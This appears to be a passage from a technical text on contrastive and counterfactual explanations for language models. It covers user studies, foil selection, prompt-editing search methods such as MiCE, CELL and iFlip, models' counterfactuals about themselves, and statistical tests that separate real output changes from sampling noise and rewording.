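Yin and Neubig also ran a user study. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a prompt, two candidates for the next word and, in most cases, a set of influence scores for the prompt. They guessed which candidate GPT-2 had given the higher probability. They made 4,000 guesses, 800 in each of five conditions. GPT-2 had given the wrong word the higher probability in half of the examples. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses and the percentage of explanations that participants called useful.

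| Explanation shown | All examples | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong | Called useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient times input, plain | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Erasure, plain | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

The gains are very small. Out of 800 guesses, participants got 13 more right with contrastive scores than with plain ones for gradient times input, and 12 more for erasure. They guessed correctly 491 times without an explanation, and only 34 more times with the best one.

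Yin and Neubig report that the overall advantage of contrastive explanations is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.050, exactly at the usual threshold. But each participant saw the same kind of explanation for 40 sentences in a row about one pair of words. The 800 guesses per condition came from only 20 combinations of a person and a word pair, so a few easy pairs could produce a gap of this size.

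Their statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and word pairs, estimates that contrastive explanations helped where GPT-2 was right but not where it was wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the raw percentages suggest the opposite.

When GPT-2 was wrong, participants' accuracy stayed close to chance, at about 50 per cent. They seem to have mostly picked the word that made sense, which worked only when GPT-2 had done the same. The explanations did little to help them predict its mistakes, although predicting mistakes is one of the main reasons to want an explanation. For erasure, contrast raised the share of explanations that participants called useful by 18 percentage points but raised participants' accuracy by only 1.5 points, so people's opinion of an explanation is evidently a poor guide to how much it helps them.

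### Who chooses the foil?

One objection to contrastive explanations is that whoever picks the foil can influence the result. Suppose a model screens job applications by writing "reject", "waitlist" or "interview", and an applicant's name lowers the logit of "interview" by 2 but leaves the other two unchanged. If the model writes "reject", the name's influence score is 2 when the foil is "interview" and 0 when it is "waitlist". A company that wanted to appear fair could publish only the score of 0.

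Lipton would reply that these are correct answers to different questions. In his example, a farmer blames a famine in India on drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government's failure to store food. The farmer compares this year with other years, and the official compares India with other countries that had droughts. Similarly, once someone has chosen a foil, the scores depend only on the model and the scoring method. Contrastive scores therefore aren't arbitrary, but people can still report them selectively.

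People supply a foil themselves if the explanation leaves it out, so omitting it doesn't solve the problem either. Hilton (1991) argues that we can't understand a causal question without knowing the contrast it implies. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty". This is a good explanation of why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but not of why he drank water rather than tea. Jacovi and colleagues add that a reader may assume a different foil from the one the explanation concerns.

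Scores without a named foil still have an implicit one. A log-probability score compares the target with the other tokens the model was likely to write. A single-logit score in effect compares the target with an imaginary token whose logit never changes. Naming the foil at least lets readers see the comparison and object to it.

The exact choice of foil may also matter less than it seems, because many foils lead to similar explanations. Yin and Neubig took frequent words as targets, compared each one with 10,000 foils in 500 sentences, and grouped the foils that produced similar scores. For the target "he", one group consisted of feminine pronouns such as "she", "her" and "herself". For "page", one group consisted of plural nouns. For "black", one group consisted of colours and another of nationalities and places. Using one foil from each group would therefore cover most of the differences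 between explanations.

A user could also adopt a fixed rule, such as always using the second most likely word as the foil. This prevents the user from deliberately selecting a foil, but the second most likely word may be a near-synonym of the target, or "waitlist" in the hiring example. For real mistakes, there may be no suitable foil. Tan and colleagues found a clean target and foil for only 17 to 41 per cent of the failures they collected, depending on the benchmark.

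Jacovi and colleagues' ranking of foils is a better check for someone who suspects that a particular word influenced the model's choice. An auditor who tested the applicant's name against every possible decision would find "interview" at the top of the list, regardless of which foil the company published.

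## Contrastive prompts that change the answer

Contrastive scores explain why a model wrote one word rather than another in response to a fixed prompt. People who can change the prompt often want to know which small change would have produced a different answer. In *CELL your Model*, Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024) use the term "contrastive prompt" for a slightly edited prompt that produces a different answer. For example, if a model completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking" and "Can you stop the baby from" with "crying", the second prompt is a contrastive prompt for the first.

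A high score for "dog" only suggests that changing the word might change the output, whereas a contrastive prompt is found by running the model on the changed text. The contrastive prompt also provides the second case that Lipton's rule requires, so the explanation is the difference between the two prompts. The method can work with only the text that the model produces.

### Stating the problem as a search

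Most edits to a prompt change the answer in some way, if only in its wording, so the user has to specify which differences count. Write x₀ for the original prompt, x for an edited one and LLM(x) for the model's answer to x. Luss and colleagues look for the x that solves

minimise f(x₀, x) subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

Here f measures the size of the edit, g measures how much the new answer differs from the old one in the way the user cares about, and δ is the smallest difference that counts. For example, g could measure whether the answers contradict each other.

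Nobody can solve the problem of finding the smallest edit that changes the answer exactly for ordinary text, because there are too many edits to try. With 1,000 possible replacements for each word, a 20-word prompt has 20,000 one-word edits and 190 million two-word edits. Practical methods try a small fraction of them, so they find a small edit but can't guarantee that it is the smallest.

"Smallest" can also mean two things. An edit is minimal if no smaller edit succeeds, and irreducible if no part of it would succeed alone. The earlier model outputs yes when 0.4a + 0.1b + 0.1c is at least 0.5. Removing a changes its answer, and so does removing both b and c. Both edits are irreducible, but only removing a is minimal. Removing both a and b also works, but that edit is not irreducible, because removing a is enough.

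Irreducible sets also differ between the two cases that have the same Shapley values. When either of two clues is enough for an answer, the only irreducible set is the pair, but when the model needs both clues, each one is an irreducible set by itself.

The search can instead look for what the model needs to keep behaving as it does. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses delta debugging, a technique from software testing, to cut the worked examples in a prompt down to a minimal necessary subset. This subset was mostly the logical structure of the examples, such as identifiers and logical expressions, and most of the ordinary prose was unnecessary.

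### MiCE, a forerunner for classifiers

The search is easier for a classifier, because a change of label is unambiguous. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) trained a second model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. To explain a prediction, MiCE blanks out the words with the largest gradient norms, and the editor refills the gaps to fit the other label. MiCE varies the share of words blanked, up to 55 per cent, to find a low share that still changes the prediction.

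MiCE changed the predicted label for every film review in the test, altering 17 per cent of the words on average. It changed the label for 99 per cent of newsgroup posts, altering an average of 26 per cent of the words, and for 92 per cent of reading-comprehension questions, altering an average of 33 per cent.

Some of the edits exposed a fault in the classifier. One changed the rating at the end of a film review from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier switched to "negative" although the text was still overwhelmingly favourable. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 small edits and found that MiCE changed numerical ratings far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict. The classifier had evidently learned to rely more on the rating than on the rest of the review.

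Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE's edits may not be irreducible, because checking every part of an edit would take too much computation. MiCE also needs the classifier's gradients and a fixed list of labels, which a chatbot that answers in free text doesn't have.

### CELL: mask, refill, ask again

CELL, the method of Luss and colleagues, replaces the label with a score that compares two answers. The contradiction score uses a separate model to estimate the probability that the new answer contradicts the original one, then subtracts the probability that the original answer contradicts itself, which should be close to zero. The preference score uses another model to estimate which answer is the more helpful reply to the original prompt. A third score, for summaries, is higher when an edit changes the answer but keeps the prompt similar. *ICX360*, an IBM toolkit (Wei, Luss and colleagues,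 2025), includes CELL and adds a fourth score based on whether the new answer still follows from the original prompt.

The search has four steps:

1. Split the prompt into pieces of one, two or three consecutive words.
2. Mask a piece and have T5, a model trained to fill gaps, write a replacement, which may be longer or shorter than the original.
3. Run the model being explained on the edited prompt.
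4. Score the new answer against the original one. Stop if the score reaches the threshold, and otherwise edit the most promising prompts further.

A simple version, m-CELL, tries editing each piece of the prompt in turn, keeps the best edit, and repeats with the remaining pieces. A prompt with 20 pieces could take 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 runs, and a long document far more. The full version has a fixed budget of runs. It starts with a batch of edited prompts, some new and some built on earlier edits, then repeatedly narrows the batch and tries more variations of the prompts that remain. When Luss and colleagues applied it to news summaries, the number of runs levelled off as the documents got longer.

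In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked about right-wing conservatism and suggested that political trends are complex. It gave the opposite answer when the prompt omitted "right-wing". In another example, the model gave an informative reply about its job only after CELL changed "worst" to "most important". Luss and colleagues attribute this difference to the model's safety training.

One experiment compared CELL with asking Llama 3.1 8B to edit the prompt, with as few changes as possible, so that the answer would contradict the original. On 500 questions about moral issues, CELL's prompts led to a contradiction in 75 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the temperature, compared with 12 to 15 per cent for the prompts Llama wrote on request. A third model more often judged CELL's prompts to be closer in meaning to the original, so CELL's higher rate didn't come from making bigger changes.

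The comparison favours CELL, which can test many edits and keep one that works, while the other method made only one attempt, without testing it. Giving both the same number of attempts would be fairer. Even so, the result shows that a model of this size can't reliably predict which edit will reverse its own answer.

The next table covers Llama 3.1 8B and the 70B model. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts for which CELL found an edit that reached the threshold. The edit distance is the number of words added, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the prompt.

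| Score | Words per piece | 8B: flip rate | 8B: edit distance | 70B: flip rate | 70B: edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 1 | 89 | 0.16 | 88 | 0.17 |
| Preference | 2 | 95 | 0.21 | 95 | 0.22 |
| Preference | 3 | 95 | 0.29 | 93 | 0.29 |
| Contradiction | 1 | 58 | 0.19 | 66 | 0.19 |
| Contradiction | 2 | 71 | 0.26 | 79 | 0.25 |
| Contradiction | 3 | 68 | 0.32 | 78 | 0.32 |

For the 8B model, the contradiction flip rates of 58 to 71 per cent in the second test are lower than the 75 to 85 per cent in the first, although both tests used the same questions. Luss and colleagues don't explain the gap. A stricter threshold in the second test is one possible reason.

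Making an answer less preferable is much easier than making it contradict the original answer, partly because the preference score rates the new answer as a reply to the original question. An edit that changes the meaning of the question is likely to produce a poor reply to the old question, even if it is an excellent reply to the new one. Luss and colleagues give an example in which changing a single word made the answer less helpful for this reason. Such an edit reveals little about why the model answered as it did.

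The edits are also larger than the word "minimal" suggests. At an edit distance of 0.26, CELL changes about four words in a 15-word prompt. It stops as soon as an edit succeeds and doesn't check whether part of the edit would have been enough.

### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

CELL compares one answer with another. But a model that samples its words can give different answers to the same prompt, so the two answers may differ by chance. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) therefore compares many answers to each prompt.

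In the paper's introductory example, GPT-2 was run 100 times on the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", and a classifier rated the sentiment of each story from negative to positive. Most stories were negative, but some were positive. Removing "horrible" raised the average rating above zero, although the model still wrote quite a few negative stories. "Horrible" is therefore an explanation for why the stories are negative on average, but removing it might not be enough for a user who wants a prompt that almost never produces a very negative story.

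In general, the user chooses a classifier, a way to combine its ratings and a threshold τ. Let F(S) be the combined score of the answers to prompt S, with high values meaning more of the unwanted property. A set of words E is a prompt-counterfactual explanation if

F(S) > τ, F(S without E) < τ, and F(S without E′) ≥ τ for every smaller part E′ of E

The last condition, irreducibility, doesn't require E to be the smallest set that works, so one prompt can have several explanations of different sizes.

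The algorithm first replaces one word at a time with underscores, generates a batch of answers for each version and computes F. Any word that brings F below the threshold by itself is an explanation. The algorithm then tries combinations of words, beginning with pairs, and skips any that contain an explanation it has already found. With 10 answers per version, a ten-word headline requires 110 answers for the original and the single-word masks, and up to 450 more for the pairs. Goethals and colleagues stop the search after five explanations or 60 seconds.

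They ran three case studies with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, a small open model.

In the first experiment, the models continued news headlines into articles, and a classifier labelled each article left, centre or right. The researchers chose headlines that usually led to right-leaning articles and looked for words that, when masked, brought the share of such articles below half. One headline was "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". Llama and OLMo each continued it into a right-leaning article 8 times out of 10. For Llama, masking "RFK" reduced this to 3, as did masking "accusation" and "after" together. For OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced it to 0, and masking "to" reduced it almost as much, to 1.

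"To" has no political content, so removing it probably changed the output by disrupting the sentence. For OLMo, the algorithm found an average of 4.8 explanations per headline, out of a maximum of 5, and almost all were single words. Masking almost any word in a headline may be enough to change this model's output. The explanations are correct by the algorithm's definition, but many of them don't identify a word whose meaning affected the output.

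Some evidence suggests that the words matter as a group. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the headlines, and found 100 new headlines containing many of them. OLMo wrote right-leaning articles from 50 per cent of these, compared with 38 per cent of randomly chosen headlines. When the researchers replaced the 20 words with synonyms, the share fell to 31 per cent. They didn't try replacing other words in the same headlines, so some of the fall could be due to rewording in general.

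The second case study looked at toxic replies, which are rare, so the researchers ran each prompt 100 times and set the threshold at 5 toxic replies. Llama gave 9 toxic replies to a sentence about the website Breitbart and the Confederate flag. Masking "Bannon" reduced that to 0, as one might expect, but so did masking "Under", the first word. The researchers then had another model write new prompts around five words drawn at random from the explanations. OLMo gave toxic replies to 3.0 per cent of these, compared with 2.3 per cent when the words came from anywhere in the worst prompts. With 100 samples of each kind, such a small gap could easily be due to chance.

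In the third, the models continued long story prompts, and the algorithm masked whole sentences to find out why the results were negative. The explanations contained just over two sentences on average. One prompt parodied an argument about rights by applying it to dog ownership. For both models, the average negative score fell from nearly 1 to 0 when the algorithm masked two sentences that declared any infringement on dog ownership, and any coercion against a person's dog, immoral. Masking either sentence alone was not enough, or the algorithm would have returned that sentence by itself. As in the earlier example with two clues, removing one sentence at a time would understate the importance of both.

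This study also controlled for the effect of rewording itself. Paraphrasing the sentences in the explanations lowered OLMo's average negative score from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31. Most of the improvement therefore came from paraphrasing, regardless of which sentences were chosen. About a third of the random choices included a sentence from the explanation, which somewhat narrows the gap between the two results.

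Goethals and colleagues point out that the method can't explain default behaviour. If a model leans to the right whatever the prompt contains, no set of words will bring the score below the threshold. Finding no explanation therefore suggests that the cause lies in the model rather than the prompt.

An explanation for one prompt may not hold for another. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) add, remove or replace one concept at a time in many prompts and summarise the effects in a readable text called a constitution. Steering models with these constitutions raised the success rate by an average factor of 1.86 over methods without them, which suggests that at least some effects of the edits carry over between prompts.

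### What a successful edit shows

A successful edit shows that one change to the prompt changes the output, at least on the runs tested. Calling that edit *the* reason for the original answer is a stronger claim, and it has three problems.

Several edits can be equally valid. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with people who had edited the same 76 film reviews to reverse their meaning. The edits were similar in size, and both sets changed the classifier's prediction, but MiCE altered only 30 per cent of the words that people had altered. A method that stops at the first successful edit, as CELL does, returns one of many possible explanations, and which one it returns may depend on the order of the search. If an auditor wants to know whether an applicant's name influenced a decision, an edit that changes the applicant's job title doesn't rule that out. Changing the name might also change the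 decision, so it is better to test the name directly.

Replacement words cause a different problem, because they can introduce a new cause. Suppose someone asks a model whether it is safe to take a certain medicine with coffee, and the model's answer is yes. Replacing "coffee" with "a bottle of whisky" changes the answer to no. This shows that whisky affects the answer, but not that "coffee" was the reason for the original yes, since "tea", "water" or "breakfast" might all have produced the same answer. Similarly, changing 7/10 to 4/10 in the film review shows that a rating of 4/10 can make the classifier output "negative", but not that the rating of 7/10 was why it had output "positive".

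Masking avoids introducing new words, but the underscores are unusual input, as the result for "to" suggests. A reasonable check is to fill the same gap with several different words. If nearly every replacement changes the answer, the original word was important. If only one does, that replacement probably caused the change.

The third problem is that the model scoring the answers can be wrong, and trying many edits makes it more likely that an error will produce a false explanation. Suppose a contradiction model wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless edits. If the errors are independent, a search that tries 50 harmless edits has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that appears to succeed. The search then stops and returns that edit as the explanation. Goethals and colleagues state that they assume a good enough classifier exists. Users of CELL can guard against this problem by having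 a person, or a scoring model not used in the search, check the final pair of answers. MiCE doesn't have this problem, because the label it tries to change is the behaviour it explains.

### Counterfactuals that a model writes about itself

Asking the model what would have changed its answer would take far less computation. Suppose a model predicts that a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, and a doctor asks what would have changed the prediction. The model might answer that it would have predicted low risk at 110. Anyone can check this by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation.

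Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran this check on seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. The models predicted income, house prices and heart disease from two to four facts, such as age and education. With so few facts, the researchers could collect a model's prediction for every possible case and find the smallest change that would reverse each one. This gave them a true minimum for comparison, which can't be found for ordinary text.

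When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked but changed the input much more than necessary. All of o3's counterfactuals reversed its predictions, but they went past the nearest successful change by 16 to 50 per cent of the full range of the data, depending on the task. When o3 needed a counterfactual that would make it predict a high house price, 46 per cent of the time it chose the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of floors, bedrooms and bathrooms. A reader can learn almost nothing from that example about where o3's prediction changes.

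When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the changes were usually too small to do so. On the income task, the share of changes that reversed the prediction fell from an average of 97 per cent to 36 per cent. Across all models and tasks, only 15 per cent of the changes matched a true minimum.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out unstable predictions as the cause of the failures, because 91 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings. They also ruled out poor arithmetic, at least for the reasoning models, which almost always identified the closest of several cases. The models seemed to fail because they made no attempt to predict their own behaviour. In 30 reasoning traces, a version of DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about how some external classifier would decide, and never about what it would predict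 itself. Telling it to consider its own predictions raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 per cent.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, report better results for large models on ordinary text. They asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to classify film reviews and to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then to make a minimal edit that would reverse their own judgment. On film reviews, the share of edits that did so rose from 4 per cent for the smallest Llama model to 89 per cent for the largest, and from 12 to 87 per cent for Qwen. Across both tasks, the share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

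The two studies are compatible, because the tasks require different information. A model can reverse a judgment about a film review by replacing "dull" with "engaging", which would change almost any competent reader's mind. A large model can therefore succeed using general information about what makes a review positive, without any special information about itself. But finding the income or age at which its own prediction changes requires information about its own threshold. Kalyvas and colleagues could have separated these abilities by having each model also write edits for a different model. If those edits worked as often as the ones each model wrote for itself, the high success rates would reflect general information about the task.

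Kalyvas and colleagues also had the model list the words behind its judgment before editing them. This usually made the edits smaller and brought them closer to the words that people had marked as important. They conclude that the list made the explanations look better but less faithful. Their figures support only the first claim. Averaged over all 20 combinations of model and task, 63 per cent of the edits worked with the list and 62 per cent without it. The average was 65 per cent when the model wrote its edit in the same conversation as its original judgment. The list therefore made the explanations more convincing without noticeably changing their accuracy, which is still a reason not to judge an explanation by how sensible it looks.

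### iFlip: check the edit and try again

All of these studies gave the model one attempt. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents iFlip, a method that lets a language model try repeatedly. The language model edits the text, and the classifier being explained labels the result. If the label doesn't change to the intended one, the language model revises its edit using feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a list of words with high influence scores, or a written critique. The loop ends at the first success or after a fixed number of rounds.

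The main tests used BERT as the classifier, an older and much smaller model than the ones that wrote the edits, so the results don't measure what a model knows about itself. Compared with three earlier methods, iFlip raised the share of successful edits by 79 per cent on average, but its edited texts were 5 per cent less similar to the originals.

The feedback helped less than one might expect. The table shows the percentage of OLMo2-7B's edits that changed the classifier's label. In the inference task, the classifier judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, and the language model edits one of the two.

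| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Inference, first sentence edited | Inference, second sentence edited | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (FIZLE, an earlier method) | 59 | 31 | 31 | 40 | 40 |
| Repeated attempts, no feedback | 96 | 74 | 51 | 78 | 75 |
| Feedback: random words | 97 | 79 | 67 | 76 | 80 |
| Feedback: top words by SHAP | 97 | 80 | 59 | 76 | 78 |
| Feedback: top words by AttnLRP | 98 | 77 | 60 | 81 | 79 |
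| Feedback: classifier's confidence | 96 | 78 | 66 | 83 | 81 |

Most of the improvement over a single attempt comes from checking the edit and trying again. Listing random words as the important ones worked slightly better on average than listing the words that SHAP or AttnLRP scored highest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language models often rephrased whole sentences instead of focusing on the listed words. The influence scores still helped somewhat, since listing the highest-scoring words instead of the lowest-scoring ones led to 11 per cent fewer edits and about 1 per cent more successes.

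The loop's stopping point also matters. When Wang and colleagues let the language model keep revising after an edit had already changed the label, some later revisions changed it back.

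## Telling a real change in output from noise

Every search for a contrastive prompt tries many edits and keeps one that seems to change the answer. But the answer can change for reasons unrelated to the edit's content. The software draws each token at random, so even an unchanged prompt can produce different answers, and some models change their answers after almost any rewording. A search that ignores these two effects will return false explanations.

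### False explanations from sampling noise

Suppose a model writes right-leaning articles 70 per cent of the time, whichever word of the headline we mask, so that no single word matters. As in the earlier headline study, we generate ten articles for each masked version and accept a word as an explanation if fewer than five of them lean right. For any one word, the chance that this happens by luck is

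P(at most 4 out of 10) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.047

where the sum runs from k = 0 to 4 and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k articles out of ten. With 20 words to test, we should expect 20 × 0.047 = 0.95 false explanations, and there is a 62 per cent chance of at least one. If the search then moves on to pairs, the 19 remaining words form 171 pairs, which would add about eight more.

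The choice of prompts can make this worse. Researchers usually study prompts that showed the trait often in a first batch of answers, and some of those prompts did so only by chance. If a prompt's true rate is 60 per cent instead of 70, each word has a 17 per cent chance of being mistaken for an explanation.

Larger samples greatly reduce the risk of mistaking noise for a real change. With 100 articles per version and a true rate of 70 per cent, the chance that fewer than 50 lean right is about 1 in 100,000. Searching with ten articles and then generating a fresh batch only for each edit that passes takes less compute, and a false explanation has only a 4.7 per cent chance of passing again.

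A permutation test measures how likely a difference between two batches is to arise by chance. In the earlier example, Llama wrote 8 right-leaning articles out of 10 from the original headline about RFK Jr. and 3 out of 10 with "RFK" masked. If the mask had no effect, the division of these 20 articles into two groups is arbitrary. We can therefore repeatedly divide them at random into two groups of ten and count how often the first group gets at least 8 of the 11 right-leaning articles. This happens in 3.5 per cent of random divisions, which is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the mask has no effect.

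The headline has ten words, so testing each one gives ten chances of a fluke. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the usual threshold of 5 per cent by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.5 per cent. "RFK" has a p-value of 3.5 per cent, which would pass if it were the only word tested but fails after the correction. For OLMo, the fall from 8 to 0 after masking "Trump" has a p-value of 0.04 per cent, and the fall from 8 to 1 after masking "to" has a p-value of 0.3 per cent, so both pass. Sampling noise is therefore an unlikely explanation for the odd result with "to", and the main suspected cause is the disruption of the sentence.

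### Comparing sets of free-text answers

That test needs a label to count, such as "right-leaning". Distribution-based perturbation analysis does the same shuffling with free text. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar introduced it in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) and revised it in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025). The revised method has four steps:

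1. Sample k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the edited one.
2. Convert each answer to an embedding, here a single vector for the whole text, and compute the cosine similarity between pairs of answers. List the similarities among the original answers, and separately list the similarities between original and edited answers.
3. Measure how far apart the distributions of the two lists are. This is the effect size.
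4. Shuffle all 2k answers into two new groups and repeat steps 2 and 3, many times over. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with an effect size at least as large as the real one) / (1 + the number of shuffles).

The similarities among the original answers show how much the model's answers vary without any edit. If the edit has no effect, an original answer should resemble an answer produced after the edit about as much as it resembles another original answer.

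For step 3, Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is based on the KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q with the midpoint M = ½(P + Q),

JSD = ½ KL(P to M) + ½ KL(Q to M)

The JSD is the same whichever distribution comes first. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

The test should shuffle the answers rather than the similarities. Ten answers to each prompt produce 45 similarities within the original group and 100 between the groups, but all 145 come from only 20 answers. A single odd answer to the original prompt lowers 9 of the similarities within that group and 10 of those between the groups. The 2024 version assumed that the similarities were interchangeable, but the 2025 version drops this assumption because similarities that share an answer are correlated.

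Rauba and colleagues tested the method on a healthcare question preceded by an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four other roles to change them: "comedian", "child", "robot from the future" and "NeurIPS reviewer" (a reviewer for a machine-learning conference). With GPT-4, only "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" caused a significant shift. With Gemma-2-9B, only three roles did, all of them medical. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models respond less consistently to such instructions, although Llama 3.1 8B matched their expectations as well as the larger models did.

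The results depend heavily on the embedding model. The table shows the effect sizes for GPT-3.5 in four of the eight roles, and a dagger marks those with a p-value below 0.05.

| Role | Ada | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | 0.07† | 0.07† | 0.03† |
| Medical supervisor | 0.17 | 0.09† | 0.08† | 0.05† |
| Comedian | 0.24 | 0.36† | 0.31† | 0.23† |
| Child | 0.33† | 0.48† | 0.41† | 0.35† |

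With Ada, the OpenAI embedding model used in most of the experiments, the medical roles appear to have no effect. With each of the other three embedding models, all eight roles have a significant effect. Two finite samples never match exactly, so the divergence is above zero even when an edit does nothing, and how far above depends on the set-up. An effect size of 0.21 can therefore be insignificant in one set-up while 0.03 is significant in another, so effect sizes are only comparable within one set-up. "Child" has the largest effect with every embedding model, which is a more reliable finding than the significance result for any single role.

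The method also has a blind spot, because it never compares the edited answers with each other. Suppose half of the original answers recommend surgery and half recommend drugs, while every edited answer recommends surgery. Two original answers agree about half the time, and so do an original answer and an edited one. The two lists look alike and the test finds almost nothing, although the edit has completely changed the advice. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which tests whether sets of machine-generated works are distinct for the purposes of intellectual property law, uses the same shuffling with a statistic that avoids this:

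average similarity within the first set + average within the second − 2 × average between the sets

If similarity is 1 for the same advice and 0 for different advice, this gives 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, well above the 0 for identical distributions.

Even a perfect test of this kind would establish rather little, because almost any change to a prompt shifts the token probabilities slightly, and with enough samples almost any edit becomes significant. In their 2024 paper, Rauba and colleagues tested paraphrases that kept the meaning of a question. The shift was significant for 5 per cent of the paraphrases with GPT-3.5, the rate expected by chance at the threshold used, but for 15 per cent with GPT-4, 25 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B and 33 per cent with Gemma-2-9B. Some of these may be false alarms from the earlier version of the test. If they are real, rewording alone can cause a significant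 shift, so a significant result for a targeted edit doesn't show that the targeted content caused it.

### When any rewording changes the answer

Changing only the separator between parts of a prompt can change a model's answers. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 500 opinion questions in three formats. The model disagreed with about half of the opinions when the separator was a line break, and with 92 per cent when it was a double bar.

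Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that models' sensitivity to wording undermines a common way to test for bias. Researchers change one attribute in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and treat any change in the answer as the effect of that attribute. But they can only edit the words that signal gender, for example by replacing "he" with "she" throughout or by changing "male" to "female" in one place. Each edit also changes the vocabulary, grammar and statistics of the text. Epidemiologists call this a compound treatment. It has a single well-defined effect only if every version leads to the same outcome, and models that react to wording violate that condition.

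Yang and colleagues mention three remedies from causal inference. Researchers can specify the edit so narrowly that its versions no longer differ in effect, try many versions and check that the effect is stable, or find conditions under which an average over versions is meaningful. Yang and colleagues use a form of the third, testing whether the targeted edit changes the output more than a baseline edit, which is a harmless rewording of the same prompt.

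Their introductory experiment used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset, in which gender was not clinically relevant. They swapped all the gendered words in each question. For the baseline edit, GPT-5.2 paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence, changing about the same share of tokens as the gender swap. The flip rate is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer changed.

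| Model (both based on DeepSeek-R1) | Flip rate, gender swap | Flip rate, paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.9 | 14.1 | 0.27 |
| 70B | 7.4 | 6.0 | 0.04 |

Swapping gender changed about one in seven of the smaller model's diagnoses, but that was only 0.8 percentage points more than paraphrasing changed, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the paraphrases, all of those changes would have been attributed to gender. The paper's abstract reports only this model. On the larger one, the gender swap changed more answers than the paraphrase did, by 1.4 percentage points, and the JSD also showed a difference (p = 0.016). The effect is small, but these results don't show that gender never matters.

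The baseline edit has to match the targeted edit in size. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of paraphrased tokens from 5 to 60 per cent, the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B on one medical question rose from 6 to 14 per cent. A long targeted edit compared with a short baseline paraphrase would therefore look important just because it is longer.

### Revisiting a medical benchmark

The main experiment repeats part of an earlier study, MedPerturb, which found that models were more sensitive than human experts to a patient's gender and style of writing. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patient descriptions: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to visit a clinic, and needed resources such as lab tests. The edits to the descriptions swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added colourful language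 such as exclamations.

Yang and colleagues used five measures to compare each edit with a paraphrase of matching size. Across four edits, three questions and two models, this gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for multiple tests, all for colourful language on the 8B model. For the question about managing at home, the share of answers that flipped was 17 percentage points higher with colourful language than with the paraphrase. No gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

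They also compared each edit with repeated answers to the unchanged prompt, which controls only for sampling noise. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 passed this easier test, including the gender swap on two questions for the 70B model. Only two of the 14 also passed the paraphrase test. This suggests that many edits do change the output, but no more than a paraphrase does. Yang and colleagues caution that the two tests also differ in other ways. The noise test uses ten sampled answers and detects any difference. The paraphrase test uses exact probabilities for two of its five measures and a majority vote of three sampled answers for the other three. It also requires one effect to exceed another, and this stricter requirement may explain some of the 12 failures.

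An edit with an obvious effect can show whether a test that rejects nearly everything is too strict. Swapping the patient's gender flipped 87 per cent of the 8B model's answers about whether the patient was male, and every measure was significant. When the patient's age was instead raised by one year, four of the five measures were not significant and the fifth was just below the threshold.

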